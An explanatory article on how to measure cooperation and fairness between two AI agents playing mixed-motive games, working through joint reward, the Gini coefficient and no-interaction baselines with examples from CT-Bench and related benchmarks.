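# Measuring cooperation and fairness between two game-playing AI agents: joint reward, the Gini coefficient and the no-interaction baseline

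## The game, the rewards and the three questions

Researchers who study cooperation between AI agents often have two of them play a game that ends with a score for each player. In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so comparing the two outcomes shows who did better. In many other games, both players can gain, for instance by trading, and neither player's score shows how well the pair did together. Three measures help describe the outcome of such games. Joint reward is the sum of the two players' points, usually stated as a share of some maximum. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe the spread of incomes, measures how unequal the two rewards are. The no-interaction baseline is the most a player could score if the two could neither trade nor help each other, so a player whose reward exceeds it has gained from the other's presence.

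Suppose a game ends with 70 points for one player and 0 for the other. We can ask how much the two produced together, how evenly they shared it, and whether each gained from dealing with the other. The scores show that they produced 70 points and that one player got all of them, but not whether either player gained. The player with 70 might have earned just as much alone, and the player with 0 might have given up a good score or never had a chance of one.

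The answers to these questions can differ only in some games. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts games by how far the players' interests agree. Under pure common interest, whatever raises one player's payoff also raises the other's, while under pure conflict it lowers the other's. Games with mixed motives cover the wide range between these extremes. Cooperation is possible in every game except those of pure conflict, which are rare. In a standard classification of 144 games in which two players have two moves each, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) points out that measurement is easy when all players receive one common reward, because that reward is the only thing to report. With mixed motives, one player can do badly even when the total is high,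 and an even split can leave both players with very little.

### The rules of CT-Bench

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CT-Bench, a mixed-motive game for agents that run on large language models. It adapts Colored Trails, a board game researchers have used since 2004 to study bargaining.

Two players, P-Red and P-Blue, start on the top-left tile of a 4 × 4 board and try to reach the bottom-right tile. Both of those tiles are green. Of the other 14, seven are red and seven are blue. Players move one tile at a time, horizontally or vertically, and give up one chip of the colour of the tile they move onto. Each player starts with 14 chips of its own colour and 2 green chips, so neither has any chips of the other's colour.

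A player that reaches the goal receives 20 points plus 5 for every chip it still holds. A player that doesn't reach it receives 0, even if it has chips left. The game ends when both players have reached the goal, when neither has the chips to move, or after three turns in a row without a move or a trade.

The figure of 70 comes from the shortest route, which takes six moves and uses six chips, five for coloured tiles and a green one for the goal. Ten chips remain, so the player's reward is 20 + 5 × 10 = 70. If both players arrive this way, the joint reward is 140, which Wyse and colleagues use as the maximum for every board.

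A chip is worth 5 points to the player who holds it at the end, if that player reaches the goal. When both players would have reached the goal by the shortest route without trading, a trade only moves points between them. A trade adds points to the total when it gets a player to the goal who would otherwise have been stuck. For example, a red chip worth 5 points to P-Red can be worth 70 to P-Blue. Most of the bargaining in CT-Bench is about how to divide that difference.

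Wyse and colleagues instruct each agent to be selfish and to cooperate only if it will strictly benefit. They also tell each agent a best route for each player and which chips that route requires, so that the games depend more on bargaining than on finding a path. In the main experiments, each model plays a copy of itself (self-play). A smaller set of games pairs different models (cross-play).

Whether each player needs the other's help depends on where the coloured tiles are. Seven red and seven blue tiles can be arranged on the board in 3,432 ways. Wyse and colleagues generated every arrangement and found the route that would leave each player missing the fewest chips. They then sorted the boards into three types and drew 80 at random from these types.

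- **Independent** (20 boards): each player has a route that it can pay for with its own chips, so each can score 70 alone. In one such game an agent running on the model Qwen-3-30B refused every contract with the words "I can get 70 points on my own".
- **Mutually Dependent** (20 boards): neither player has such a route. Each needs exactly two chips from the other, and without any dealing both score 0.
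- **Asymmetric** (40 boards): P-Red can arrive alone, while P-Blue needs at least one red chip. Without any dealing the result is 70 to 0.

A score of 70 for P-Red and 0 for P-Blue therefore means something different on each type of board. On an Asymmetric board, the players have the same scores they would have had without interacting. On a Mutually Dependent board, P-Red needed blue chips from P-Blue to reach its goal, and P-Blue gained no points in return. On an Independent board, P-Blue missed 70 points that it could have earned by ignoring P-Red.

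### Trades, promises and contracts

CT-Bench has two modes of exchange. In direct trading, a player proposes a chip swap before moving, and if the other player accepts, the chips change hands at once.

In Pay-for-Partner mode, the players exchange promises instead. P-Red might promise to pay for two of P-Blue's moves onto red tiles, in return for P-Blue paying for two of P-Red's moves onto blue tiles. Each promise falls due only when the partner tries to move onto such a tile. The player who made it can then refuse, or may have run out of the right chips.

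The published rules let us calculate how much a player gains by breaking a promise. Suppose that on a Mutually Dependent board, each player has promised to spend two chips on the other's moves. If both keep their word, each spends four chips on its own moves and two on its partner's, and finishes with 70 points. If P-Blue spends its two chips first and P-Red then refuses, P-Red spends only four chips, keeps twelve and scores 20 + 60 = 80, while P-Blue cannot finish and scores 0. The refusal gains P-Red 10 points and leaves P-Blue 70 points worse off. Economists call this the hold-up problem, in which one side commits resources early and has to trust the other to deliver later. The problem is worse on boards where both tiles next to the goal are red, because P-Blue needs P-Red for its second-to-last move, when P-Red may no longer need anything from P-Blue.

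To remedy this, players can add a contract to either mode. They negotiate it in at most eight turns before anyone moves, and a separate language model acts as judge.

- In a *Prog-Trading* contract the players agree tile by tile who will pay for whom, the judge turns the agreement into a structured record that a program carries out automatically, and a player who cannot pay what it owes scores 0.
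- An *NL-Trading* contract contains the same kind of promise but stays in the players' own words, and the judge rereads the negotiation at every turn to decide whether a proposed move falls under it.
- In a *Prog-Points* contract each player promises the other between 0 and 20 points on reaching the goal, and the program transfers them when the game ends.

### Outcomes as points in a plane

Each finished game can be plotted as a point, with P-Red's reward on the horizontal axis and P-Blue's on the vertical axis. Games with the same joint reward lie on a line that slopes down from left to right. Games in which both players get the same reward lie on the diagonal through the origin. The two players' no-interaction baselines also form a point, which is (70, 0) on an Asymmetric board. Any game above and to the right of that point is better for both players than not interacting.

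In game theory, one outcome *Pareto-dominates* another when no player is worse off and at least one is better off. It *strictly* dominates when every player is better off. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* when no attainable outcome dominates it. The table applies these definitions to an Asymmetric board on which P-Blue needs one red chip. The rewards are calculated from the scoring rule, not taken from games that Wyse and colleagues report, and they assume direct trading and shortest routes for both players.

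| Deal | P-Red | P-Blue | Compared with (70, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One red chip for one blue | 70 | 70 | Dominates, but not strictly |
| One red chip for three blue | 80 | 60 | Strictly dominates |
| One red chip for ten blue | 115 | 25 | Strictly dominates |
| Two red chips for nothing | 60 | 80 | Neither dominates the other |

In the second row, P-Red gives one chip, receives three and spends six, so it finishes with 16 − 1 + 3 − 6 = 12 chips and 80 points. P-Blue finishes with 16 + 1 − 3 − 6 = 8 chips and 60 points.

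All four deals are Pareto-efficient. Once both players have arrived by the shortest route, the total is 140, and neither can have more unless the other has less. The outcome without a deal, (70, 0), is not efficient, since three of the four deals dominate it. But efficiency is a weak criterion. It rules out only waste, so a split of 115 to 25 is as efficient as 70 to 70. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain always equals the other's loss, every outcome is efficient, so efficiency cannot distinguish between them.

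The difference between ordinary and strict dominance matters more than usual here because an even swap of chips, which looks like the natural fair deal on an Asymmetric board, leaves P-Red with exactly its baseline reward. The both-beat-baseline test in CT-Bench requires each player's reward to be strictly above its baseline, so (80, 60) passes and (70, 70) fails.

A Prog-Points contract can also lead to the same region. In one game between two copies of GPT-4.1 on an Asymmetric board, P-Red first demanded 20 points for its help and offered none. After negotiating, the agents agreed that P-Blue would pay 18 points and P-Red would pay none. If P-Red then pays for the one red tile that P-Blue needs, and both take shortest routes, P-Red would end with 70 − 5 + 18 = 83 points and P-Blue with 70 + 5 − 18 = 57. Both would beat their baselines, P-Blue by a much larger margin.

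Dominance also needs no common scale, unlike the sum of rewards. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, compare the players' payoffs to payments in two currencies with an unknown exchange rate. Ten units of currency A and three of B are better than nine of A and three of B, whatever the exchange rate. A sum depends on the scale, because multiplying one player's payoffs by 1,000 doesn't change that player's preferences but can change which outcome has the highest sum. Joint reward and the Gini coefficient of the two rewards therefore both assume that a point for one player counts as much as a point for the other. The assumption is reasonable in CT-Bench, since both players score under the same rule with chips of the same value. It would be much harder to defend for, say, a buyer who counts money saved and a seller who counts contracts signed.

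### Where the measures come from

The habit of reporting several measures side by side is older than language-model agents. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained agents by trial and error to gather apples from a shared field. Apples grow back faster where more of them are still hanging nearby, and a patch that the agents have stripped bare stays bare until the game resets. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from play for 25 steps. In such a group, Perolat and colleagues held, no single number can adequately track what is going on. They proposed four:

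- *efficiency*, the total reward of all agents relative to the length of the game;
- *equality*, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of their rewards;
- *sustainability*, the average time at which agents collect their rewards;
- *peace*, the average number of agents that are in play and not serving a time-out.

Their training runs support the claim. As the agents became better at harvesting, they emptied the field, and at the low point they gathered less than half as many apples as at the start, when they were moving at random. Later in training, efficiency and sustainability recovered while peace declined, because agents were knocking one another out of play, which left fewer of them harvesting. Inequality rose on maps where walls let one agent keep the others out of a region.

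Reporting the four numbers separately lets readers judge how much total reward a given amount of inequality is worth. Combining them into a weighted average would require making that judgement when choosing the weights, and nothing in the game determines it.

Later work only partly adopted the measures. Du and colleagues list three later papers on mixed-motive learning that use both sustainability and equality, and find that nearly all papers report total reward. Beyond that, they see little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness, and they find that most papers add measures that fit only their own task.

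Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, brought the approach to language models. In their simulation, GovSim, agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a river, decide each month how much to take, and talk between harvests. They explicitly follow Perolat and colleagues in not relying on one score, but redefine efficiency as a share of the best sustainable harvest, which makes it similar to normalised joint reward. In their results, equality alone barely distinguishes a collapse that everyone shared from the best performance in the study. Groups of agents running on Claude-3 Haiku exhausted the resource after one month in every run and reached an efficiency of only 16.7%, yet their equality was 91.0%. Groups running on GPT-4o, which performed best, reached an efficiency of 55.0% with an equality of 94.4%.

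CT-Bench, which shares an author with GovSim, still measures the total reward as a share of a maximum. It also keeps the Gini coefficient but reports it directly, so 0 means perfect equality. It has no renewable stock or beam, so it drops sustainability and peace. Wyse and colleagues add a comparison with the no-interaction baseline. They argue that an agent acting on someone's behalf has to put that person's interests first and should cooperate only where the benefit is mutual. By that standard, the deal that gave P-Red 60 points and P-Blue 80 is a failure on P-Red's part, even though the total is 140 and the split is nearly even, because P-Red would have earned 70 by walking to the goal alone.

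## Setting the maximum and computing normalised joint reward

A joint reward of 110 points is hard to interpret without knowing how many points the two players could have earned. Normalised joint reward, R/R_max, divides the players' total score, R = r1 + r2, by the highest total the researcher considers possible. There are several ways to work out R_max, and they don't always give the same value.

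### The CT-Bench maximum

Wyse and colleagues calculate the maximum joint reward, R_max, by adding up what the two players would score if each took the shortest route. The goal is three rows and three columns from the start, so that route takes 3 + 3 = 6 moves. Each player would keep 10 of its 16 chips and score 70 points, so R_max is 140.

With the right exchanges, a pair can reach 140 on every board. The colours of the tiles don't affect the calculation, because a chip of any colour is worth 5 points. The two players also have enough chips of each colour between them. A shortest route crosses five coloured tiles, so together they need at most ten chips of either colour, and they have 14 of each.

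| Rewards | Joint reward R | R/R_max |
|---|---|---|
| (70, 70) | 140 | 1.00 |
| (70, 0) | 70 | 0.50 |
| (60, 50) | 110 | 0.79 |

In the third row, both players reached the goal but lost 30 points to extra moves. When both arrive, the joint reward depends only on their total number of moves. They start with 32 chips, so after M moves they have R = 40 + 5 × (32 − M) = 200 − 5M. A joint reward of 110 therefore means 18 moves, six more than necessary. Each step away from the goal requires another step to make up for it, so detours add moves in pairs, and each pair lowers the joint reward by 10 points, or 0.07 on the normalised scale. The reward usually falls far more when a player never arrives, as the second row shows. Low values in CT-Bench therefore mostly reflect players who got stuck, and only rarely detours.

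Normalised joint reward starts at zero points rather than at what the players would score without each other, so two players who ignore each other already score 0.50 on an Asymmetric board and 1.00 on an Independent one. The share of the available gain that they captured corrects for this by subtracting what they could have scored anyway.

### Totals above 140

A maximum has to meet two conditions: some way of playing reaches it, and no way of playing exceeds it. The figure of 140 meets the first. Under direct trading it fails the second, as a calculation from the published rules shows. (Wyse and colleagues do not discuss the case.)

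Suppose P-Blue trades all 16 of its chips for one red chip and stays on the start tile. P-Red now holds 16 + 16 − 1 = 31 chips, with plenty of every colour. It walks the shortest route, keeps 25 chips and scores 20 + 5 × 25 = 145. P-Blue scores 0. The joint reward is 145, and the normalised joint reward is 145/140 = 1.04.

If P-Blue could give P-Red its chips without getting any in return, P-Red would set out with 32 chips, arrive with 26 and score 150, which is 1.07 on the normalised scale. A trade proposal in CT-Bench lists the chips a player offers and the chips it wants in return, but the published rules do not specify whether the second list can be empty.

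The excess arises because a trip to the goal uses six chips, worth 30 points to a player who arrives, but earns a bonus of only 20. One player has to make the trip, since chips are worth nothing to a player who doesn't reach the goal. If that player can receive all the chips, a second trip lowers the total by 10 points, from 150 to 140. In the swap of 16 chips for one, P-Blue is left with one wasted chip, so the difference is only 5 points. With a bonus of 30 points or more, neither deal would exceed the formula's maximum.

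P-Blue would end with nothing under such a deal, so it has no reason to accept, but a Prog-Points contract could give it one. If P-Red promised to pay P-Blue 20 points when P-Red reached its goal, the players would finish with 125 and 20. On a Mutually Dependent board, both would otherwise score 0, so both would be better off even though P-Blue never moved.

Two players need at least 12 moves, so R = 200 − 5M gives 140 as the highest total with *both players at the goal*. This is arguably still a better reference for CT-Bench than 145. Dividing by 145 would make (145, 0) the perfect game and give (70, 70) only 0.97, which is an odd standard for a benchmark about mutual benefit. In the direct-trading results, however, 1.00 is not a ceiling, and it does not guarantee an even split or even that both players arrived. For example, if P-Blue swaps its 16 chips for two, P-Red sets out with 30, arrives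 with 24 and scores exactly 140.

None of this can happen in Pay-for-Partner mode, which Wyse and colleagues use for their main results. No player can add chips to its own stock, and the game removes each chip used for a move. If only one player reaches the goal, it has at most its original 16 chips left, even if its partner supplies the chips for all six moves, so it scores at most 20 + 80 = 100. If both reach the goal, their total cannot exceed 140. Contracts do not raise these limits, because a Prog-Points contract moves points between the players without changing their sum, and a Prog-Trading contract supplies a chip only at the moment a move consumes it. The true maximum in this mode is therefore 140, and a normalised joint reward above 100/140 = 0.71 means that both players reached the goal.

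### Formulas, searches and scripts

A formula for the maximum is quick to compute and easy to check, but it gives only the total for the best play its designer thought of. GovSim, a simulation of shared fishing and grazing, is another example. The stock starts at 100 units and doubles each month up to that limit, so a group can take 50 units a month indefinitely. Piatti and colleagues therefore set the maximum at 600 units over 12 months. But a group that took 50 units a month for 11 months and emptied the lake in the last would collect 550 + 100 = 650. GovSim's efficiency measure is capped at 1, so this group gets the same score as one that took 600 and left the stock intact. The cap makes sense if the aim is to measure sustainable harvesting, but it also hides errors in the maximum that an uncapped ratio, such as the one in CT-Bench, would reveal by rising above 1.

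Exhaustive search avoids this problem by checking every possible course of play and keeping the highest total. In the smallest games, a reader can do this by eye. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on four standard games in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff but raises the group's total. In its prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. The totals are 4, 2 and 3, so the maximum is 4. A complete search of CT-Bench under direct trading would have returned 145 or 150, depending on whether the program allowed gifts.

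Search becomes impractical as games grow. In *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026), several players make binding commitments over a fixed number of turns. On small games, the researchers work backwards from the last turn to find the exact outcome of optimal play. On large games, they instead report the players' total gain over a version with no negotiation. We can use this figure to rank methods on the same game, but not to measure how far the best method falls short of the maximum.

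Benac and colleagues' exact solution for small games gives the outcome when every player bargains optimally *for itself*, so even that is not a maximum joint reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives each player a higher reward whatever the other does, so optimal selfish play leads to a total of 2. Two defectors would score 100% against that total but 50% against the joint maximum of 4.

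A third method is to write a program that plays as ideal partners would and record its total. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) ran such a script in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, and it completed 204 tasks on average, slightly more than the roughly 200 their formula had predicted. A script's total is known to be achievable and reflects details that a formula may miss. Another way of playing might still do better, so this method is most reliable in games where the best action at each step is obvious.

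### First-best surplus and the cost of delay

A fourth reference, from economic theory, is *first-best surplus*, the largest total gain two parties could make if they shared all relevant information and aimed only to maximise that total. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, use it to judge language-model agents that bargain over a supply contract. The buyer resells goods at $60 each, and the seller makes them for $30. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40.

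The payment cancels out of the total because the seller receives whatever the buyer pays, so only the quantity matters. An extra unit costs $30 and brings in $60 if it sells, so it is worth making if the chance of selling it is at least one half. Demand in the model follows a bell curve, so the best quantity equals average demand. With the published spread of 10 units, expected sales at that quantity are about 4 units below the average. First-best surplus is therefore about 60 × 76 − 30 × 80 = $2,160 when demand is high and 60 × 36 − 30 × 40 = $960 when it is low.

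This method is reliable when researchers know both sides' costs and values exactly, which they do here because they wrote them into the game. In a real negotiation, researchers would have to estimate those costs and values.

In 2,160 negotiations, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with a copy of itself. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of first-best surplus. Most of the 4.6-percentage-point shortfall came from contracts for the wrong quantity.

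That figure gives a deal in the fifth round the same value as the same deal in the first. Liang and Xu also computed a discounted version, in which each party's profit shrinks by a fixed factor for every round after the first. With a factor of 0.9, for example, a deal in the third round keeps 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of its value. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, and after discounting they captured only 66.2% of first-best surplus. Delay accounts for 29.2 points of the 33.8-point loss, and the other 4.6 points were already missing before discounting.

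The two percentages describe the same play but support opposite verdicts, and they also rank the models differently. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash both captured 98.7% without discounting. With discounting, Qwen3-Max, which needed 3.75 rounds on average, came last of the nine models at 50.8%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which needed 2.45, came first at 79.3%.

The agents can also be compared with ideally rational bargainers playing the same game. Those bargainers would take 1.25 rounds on average to reach a deal, because the seller doesn't know the buyer's demand and sometimes needs a second round. They would capture 100% of first-best surplus without discounting and 96.4% with it. The agents captured 66.2% with discounting, which is 69% of what ideally rational bargainers would capture (66.2/96.4).

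Which figure to use depends on whether delay makes a deal less valuable in the setting of interest. Liang and Xu recommend the undiscounted figure for judging the quality of the deals and treat the discounted one as a stress test. They point out that a round between two language models takes seconds, and that how much delay matters in practice depends on things such as human review and approval. The discounted result also depends heavily on the discount factors they chose, which went as low as 0.4 per round for one party. When both parties had a factor of 0.9, the agents captured 74.7%. CT-Bench does not lower scores for delay, so a pair that negotiates a contract for eight turns can still score 1.00.

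The result also depends on how bad deals are scored. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which evaluates agents as buyers and sellers, also reports the total as a share of the possible surplus, but scores a deal as 0 if it leaves either side worse off than no deal. Liang and Xu count the surplus from such deals in full. In their data, one side accepted a loss in 138 negotiations, or 6.4%, but these deals lowered the overall result by less than 0.6 points because the other side's profit outweighed the loss. Scoring them as 0 would lower the result by a further 5.8 points, from 95.4% to about 90%. The best model in *From Chats to Markets*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, captured 0.54 of the possible total. Comparing that with 95.4% would be a poor way to judge which agents bargain better, because the tasks and scoring rules both differ.

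### What the total cannot show

Even with a sound maximum, normalised joint reward does not measure how the points were divided. In a trust game used by Tewolde and colleagues, the first player decides whether to invest and the second decides whether to share the returns. If the first invests and the second shares, each gets 10. If the second keeps everything, the first gets 0 and the second gets 20. Both outcomes reach the maximum total of 20, so both have a normalised joint reward of 1, even though the second player betrayed the first in one of them.

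Adding the two players' rewards also assumes that a point is worth the same to both. In the supply contract, for example, the parties might reach a $1,000 deal in the second round, when the buyer's discount factor is 0.4 and the seller's is 0.9. An even split then has a discounted total of 0.4 × $500 + 0.9 × $500 = $650. If the buyer gets $200 and the seller gets $800, the total is 0.4 × $200 + 0.9 × $800 = $800. The second split looks more efficient only because more of the money goes to the seller, whose dollars lose less value.

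Clyman (1995), in *Measures of Joint Performance in Dyadic Mixed-Motive Negotiations*, argued that every possible measure of how well two negotiators did together will, in some settings, favour particular ways of dividing the gains. Joint reward does this in CT-Bench's direct trading, because the highest total requires one player to end with nothing.

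## Measuring inequality between two players with the Gini coefficient

In CT-Bench's direct trading, a game that ends (140, 0) and a game that ends (70, 70) have the same joint reward. The first has a Gini coefficient of 0.5 and the second has one of 0, because the coefficient depends on how the players divide the points, not on the total.

### The formula for two players

The general formula works for a group of any size. It takes the average gap between two members' rewards and divides it by twice the average reward. MathWorld, an online mathematics reference, gives it for n members with rewards x1 to xn:

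G = (sum of |xi − xj| over all i and j) / (2 × n² × mean)

The sum runs over all n² ordered pairs, so it counts each pair twice and compares each member with itself. For two players, it simplifies in four steps.

1. The four ordered pairs have gaps of 0, |r1 − r2|, |r2 − r1| and 0, which add up to 2|r1 − r2|.
2. Dividing by n² = 4 gives an average gap of |r1 − r2|/2.
3. The mean reward is (r1 + r2)/2, so twice the mean is r1 + r2.
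4. The coefficient is therefore G = |r1 − r2| / (2(r1 + r2)).

Wyse and colleagues use this two-player form in CT-Bench. A game that ends (80, 60), for example, has a Gini coefficient of 20/(2 × 140) = 0.07.

The Gini coefficient G is easier to interpret in terms of s, the poorer player's share of the total. If the total is R and the poorer player has m points, the richer player has R − m and the gap is R − 2m. Dividing the gap by 2R gives G = 1/2 − m/R, or G = 1/2 − s. A Gini coefficient of 0.25 means that the poorer player got a quarter of the points, as in (105, 35), and 0.4 means that it got a tenth. G is also the fraction of the total that the richer player would have to give the poorer player to make the rewards equal, which in (105, 35) is 35 points out of 140.

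Because G falls by exactly as much as s rises, an average G can be converted to an average s in the same way. In Pay-for-Partner games without contracts, LLaMA Maverick had the lowest average Gini coefficient of the six models Wyse and colleagues tested (0.05), and GPT-4.1 had the highest (0.28). Excluding games in which both players scored 0, the poorer player's share averaged about 45% with LLaMA Maverick and 22% with GPT-4.1.

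On a plot of one player's reward against the other's, games with the same Gini coefficient lie on a straight line through the origin or on its mirror image across the diagonal. Moving outwards along either line multiplies both rewards by the same factor, which leaves G unchanged.

We can also apply the formula to quantities other than final rewards, and the results may be very different. Wyse and colleagues describe Prog-Points contracts on Asymmetric boards as often highly unequal. On 39% of those boards, only one player was to receive any points from the other. For example, the promised payments in the GPT-4.1 contract where P-Blue paid 18 points and P-Red paid none have a Gini coefficient of 0.5. The final rewards calculated earlier for that deal, (83, 57), have a coefficient of only 26/280 ≈ 0.09, so this one-sided contract led to a much more equal outcome than the (70, 0) without a deal.

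### A measure made for populations

The Italian statistician Corrado Gini designed the coefficient to summarise how unevenly a whole population shares its income or wealth. Ceriani and Verme (2012), in *The origins of the Gini index*, trace it to his 1912 book *Variabilità e mutabilità*, where they found at least 13 formulations of it. Pellegrino (2024), in *The Gini coefficient*, follows its development through work by Gini and the statistician Gaetano Pietra in 1914 and 1915.

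That later work connected the coefficient to the Lorenz curve, which economists still use to explain it. The curve shows what share of income goes to the poorest tenth of the population, the poorest fifth and so on. If everyone has the same income, the curve is a straight diagonal line. Otherwise it falls below the diagonal. The Gini coefficient is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the total area under the diagonal.

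With two players, the curve consists of two straight pieces that meet halfway along at height s, so s determines the whole curve. The region between the curve and the diagonal is a triangle. Its vertical gap in the middle is 1/2 − s, so its area is half of that. Dividing this area by 1/2, the area under the diagonal, gives a Gini coefficient of 1/2 − s.

### Why the maximum is 0.5, and when to rescale

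If one member of a group of n has all X points, that member differs by X from each of the other n − 1. With each pair counted twice, the gaps add up to 2(n − 1)X. The denominator, 2 × n² × mean, equals 2nX, so G = (n − 1)/n = 1 − 1/n. No division of non-negative rewards gives a higher value. The maximum is 0.5 for two players, 0.83 for six and 0.999 for a thousand, and it reaches 1 only in an infinite population, as MathWorld points out.

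For a country's incomes, the maximum Gini coefficient is so close to 1 that economists usually give the range as 0 to 1. Some AI papers use the same range for small groups, where it is wrong. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025), in which language-model agents represent six parties negotiating over a sports complex, gives the range as 0 to 1, but the maximum under its formula is 5/6. The mistake matters more with two players, because a reader who assumes a maximum of 1 will take 0.5 for moderate inequality when it means that one player got everything.

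Multiplying G by n/(n − 1) gives it a range of 0 to 1 for any group size. For two players, this doubles the coefficient. García and colleagues found values between 0.11 and 0.15 for GPT-4o Mini across six ways of prompting it. In CT-Bench, LLaMA Scout averaged 0.15. The two studies use different tasks and scores, so their figures can't be compared to tell which agents are fairer. Group size also matters, since 0.15 is 18% of the maximum for six parties and 30% of the maximum for two.

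Rescaling can reverse a comparison within one study. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) trained groups of 2 to 64 agents to harvest a simulated fishery. In one setting with scarce fish, pairs had an average Gini coefficient of 0.056 and groups of eight had 0.075, so the pairs look more equal. After rescaling, the pairs have 0.056 × 2 ≈ 0.111 and the groups of eight have 0.075 × 8/7 ≈ 0.086.

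Rescaling also has a statistical justification. Deltas (2003), in *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient*, showed that the coefficient is biased downwards in small populations when incomes follow any of three common distributions, and argued that the problem is far more general. For example, suppose two people's incomes are drawn at random from an exponential distribution, in which most incomes are small and a few are large. The Gini coefficient of the whole distribution is 0.5. The first person's share of the two people's joint income is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the poorer person's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1/2. That share averages 1/4, so the average G is 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25, and doubling it recovers 0.5. The correction isn't always this exact. If incomes are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the true value is 0.33, while two draws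 average 0.19 before doubling and 0.39 after.

That reasoning applies when a group is a sample from a larger population. The two players in a CT-Bench game are the entire group, so their coefficient isn't an estimate and has no bias to correct. Rescaling is still useful for measuring how close a group came to the most unequal division possible for its size.

Rescaling also has drawbacks, and *Difference in Two Versions of Gini's Coefficient of Inequality* gives examples. The rescaled coefficient is 1 whether one person out of two or one person out of two thousand has all the income, although income is arguably far more concentrated in the second case. It is even higher for that group of two than for a society in which two people out of a million have everything. Copying a group also lowers the rescaled coefficient. The rewards (70, 0) and (70, 70, 0, 0) both have an ordinary Gini coefficient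 of 0.5, but their rescaled coefficients are 1 and 0.67.

Two-player games can be compared with or without the finite sample correction, as long as everyone makes the same choice, but software packages differ in whether they apply it. The ineq package for R, whose code appears in the online discussion *gini coefficient finite sample correction*, leaves the correction off by default and returns 0.5 for (70, 0). A JavaScript package by Brewer (2017), *gini-ss*, always applies it and returns 1.

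Equality scores have the same ambiguity because they subtract the Gini coefficient from 1. Perolat and colleagues use the ordinary coefficient. With two players, their score would equal 1/2 + s, where s is the share held by the player with less, so it could never fall below 0.5. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, use the rescaled coefficient, which gives a score of 2s and runs from 0 to 1. They trained pairs of agents on an apple-gathering game much like the one Perolat and colleagues used. One training method reached an equality score of 0.88, which means the agent with less had 44% of the apples. With the ordinary coefficient, the same result would score 0.94.

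### Other measures give the same ranking

Researchers who dislike the Gini coefficient have many alternatives, but with two players most of them order single games in exactly the same way. Suppose that an inequality measure has three properties:

- it is *symmetric*, so swapping the players' names changes nothing;
- it is *scale-free*, so multiplying both rewards by the same positive number changes nothing;
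- it falls whenever the richer player gives points to the poorer one without becoming the poorer one itself.

The second property means that the measure can depend only on the players' shares of the total. The shares add up to 1, and the first property means that it doesn't matter who has which, so the measure depends only on the poorer player's share, s. A transfer from the richer player to the poorer one raises s and leaves the total unchanged, so the third property means that the measure must fall as s rises. Any two measures that fall as s rises rank all games with a positive total in the same order.

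This argument fails with three players, because describing their shares takes two numbers. The Gini coefficient is 0.36 for (2, 10, 18) and 0.33 for (5, 5, 20), so by this measure the first division is more unequal. The *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, gives the opposite order, with 0.65 for the first and 0.71 for the second.

With two players, we can convert one measure into another exactly. The standard deviation of two rewards is half the gap between them and the mean is half their sum, so the coefficient of variation is |r1 − r2|/(r1 + r2) = 2G. (This uses the standard deviation that divides by n. Many programs divide by n − 1, which makes the result larger by a factor of √2.)

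*Jain's index* comes from network engineering, where it shows whether users receive fair shares of a system's capacity. It is 1 for an even division and lower for uneven ones. For two players, it is (r1 + r2)² / (2(r1² + r2²)). If R is the sum of the two rewards and d is the gap between them, then r1² + r2² equals (R² + d²)/2, so the index is R²/(R² + d²). Since d/R = 2G, the index equals 1/(1 + 4G²), which cannot fall below 0.5.

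The ratio of the smaller reward to the larger is s/(1 − s), which equals (1 − 2G)/(1 + 2G) because s = 1/2 − G. The table gives all four measures for some divisions of 140 points.

| Rewards | Poorer player's share | Gini coefficient | Coefficient of variation | Jain's index | Smaller/larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (70, 70) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (80, 60) | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
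| (105, 35) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| (115, 25) | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| (140, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

Averages over several games can still rank results differently, because Jain's index and the ratio are not linear functions of G. Jain's index changes little when the gap between scores is small. Going from (70, 70) to (80, 60) lowers it by only 0.02, while G rises by a seventh of its range.

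Suppose model A plays three games that all end (95, 45), and model B plays two that end (70, 70) and one that ends (70, 0). A's average Gini coefficient is 0.18 and B's is 0.17, so A looks slightly less fair. But A's average Jain's index is 0.89 and B's is 0.83, so A looks clearly fairer. Which average to use depends on whether one game that leaves a player with nothing is worse than three moderately uneven games.

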